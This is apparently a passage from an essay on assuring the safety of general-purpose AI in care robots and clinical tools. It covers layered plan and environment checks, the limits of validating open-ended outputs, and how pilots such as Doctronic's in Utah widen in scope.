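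Bensalem and colleagues still use an operational design domain (ODD), but extend it to cover which tools the agent may use, how independently it may act and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. One layer checks the plan against the request and the care home's rules. A second checks the current surroundings and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third controls the robot's movements. If each layer fails in at most 1 percent of tasks, then at most 3 percent of tasks involve a failure in any layer, whether or not the failures are independent. The researchers acknowledge that estimating those rates from runs that aren't independent is an unsolved problem.

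The disagreement seems to depend mostly on the outputs. Inputs in ordinary language will always include things that nobody anticipated, even on a single hospital ward. This is manageable if the output is a form with a few fields that a program can check, but much less so if it is advice that people may act on, or a robot's movements in a kitchen, where the harm depends on what is in the bottle. Some uses narrow enough to check, such as the potassium calculation, probably don't need a general-purpose model, but others probably do, such as finding the relevant fact in pages of clinical notes.

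Narrow uses also tend to widen. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by three other companies. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which the board learned about only after the system was live. Widening the use of a lane detector usually means collecting new data and retraining it, which prompts new tests. With a general-purpose model, a company can add a drug by editing a list, so the safety process has to require a new risk assessment for each addition.
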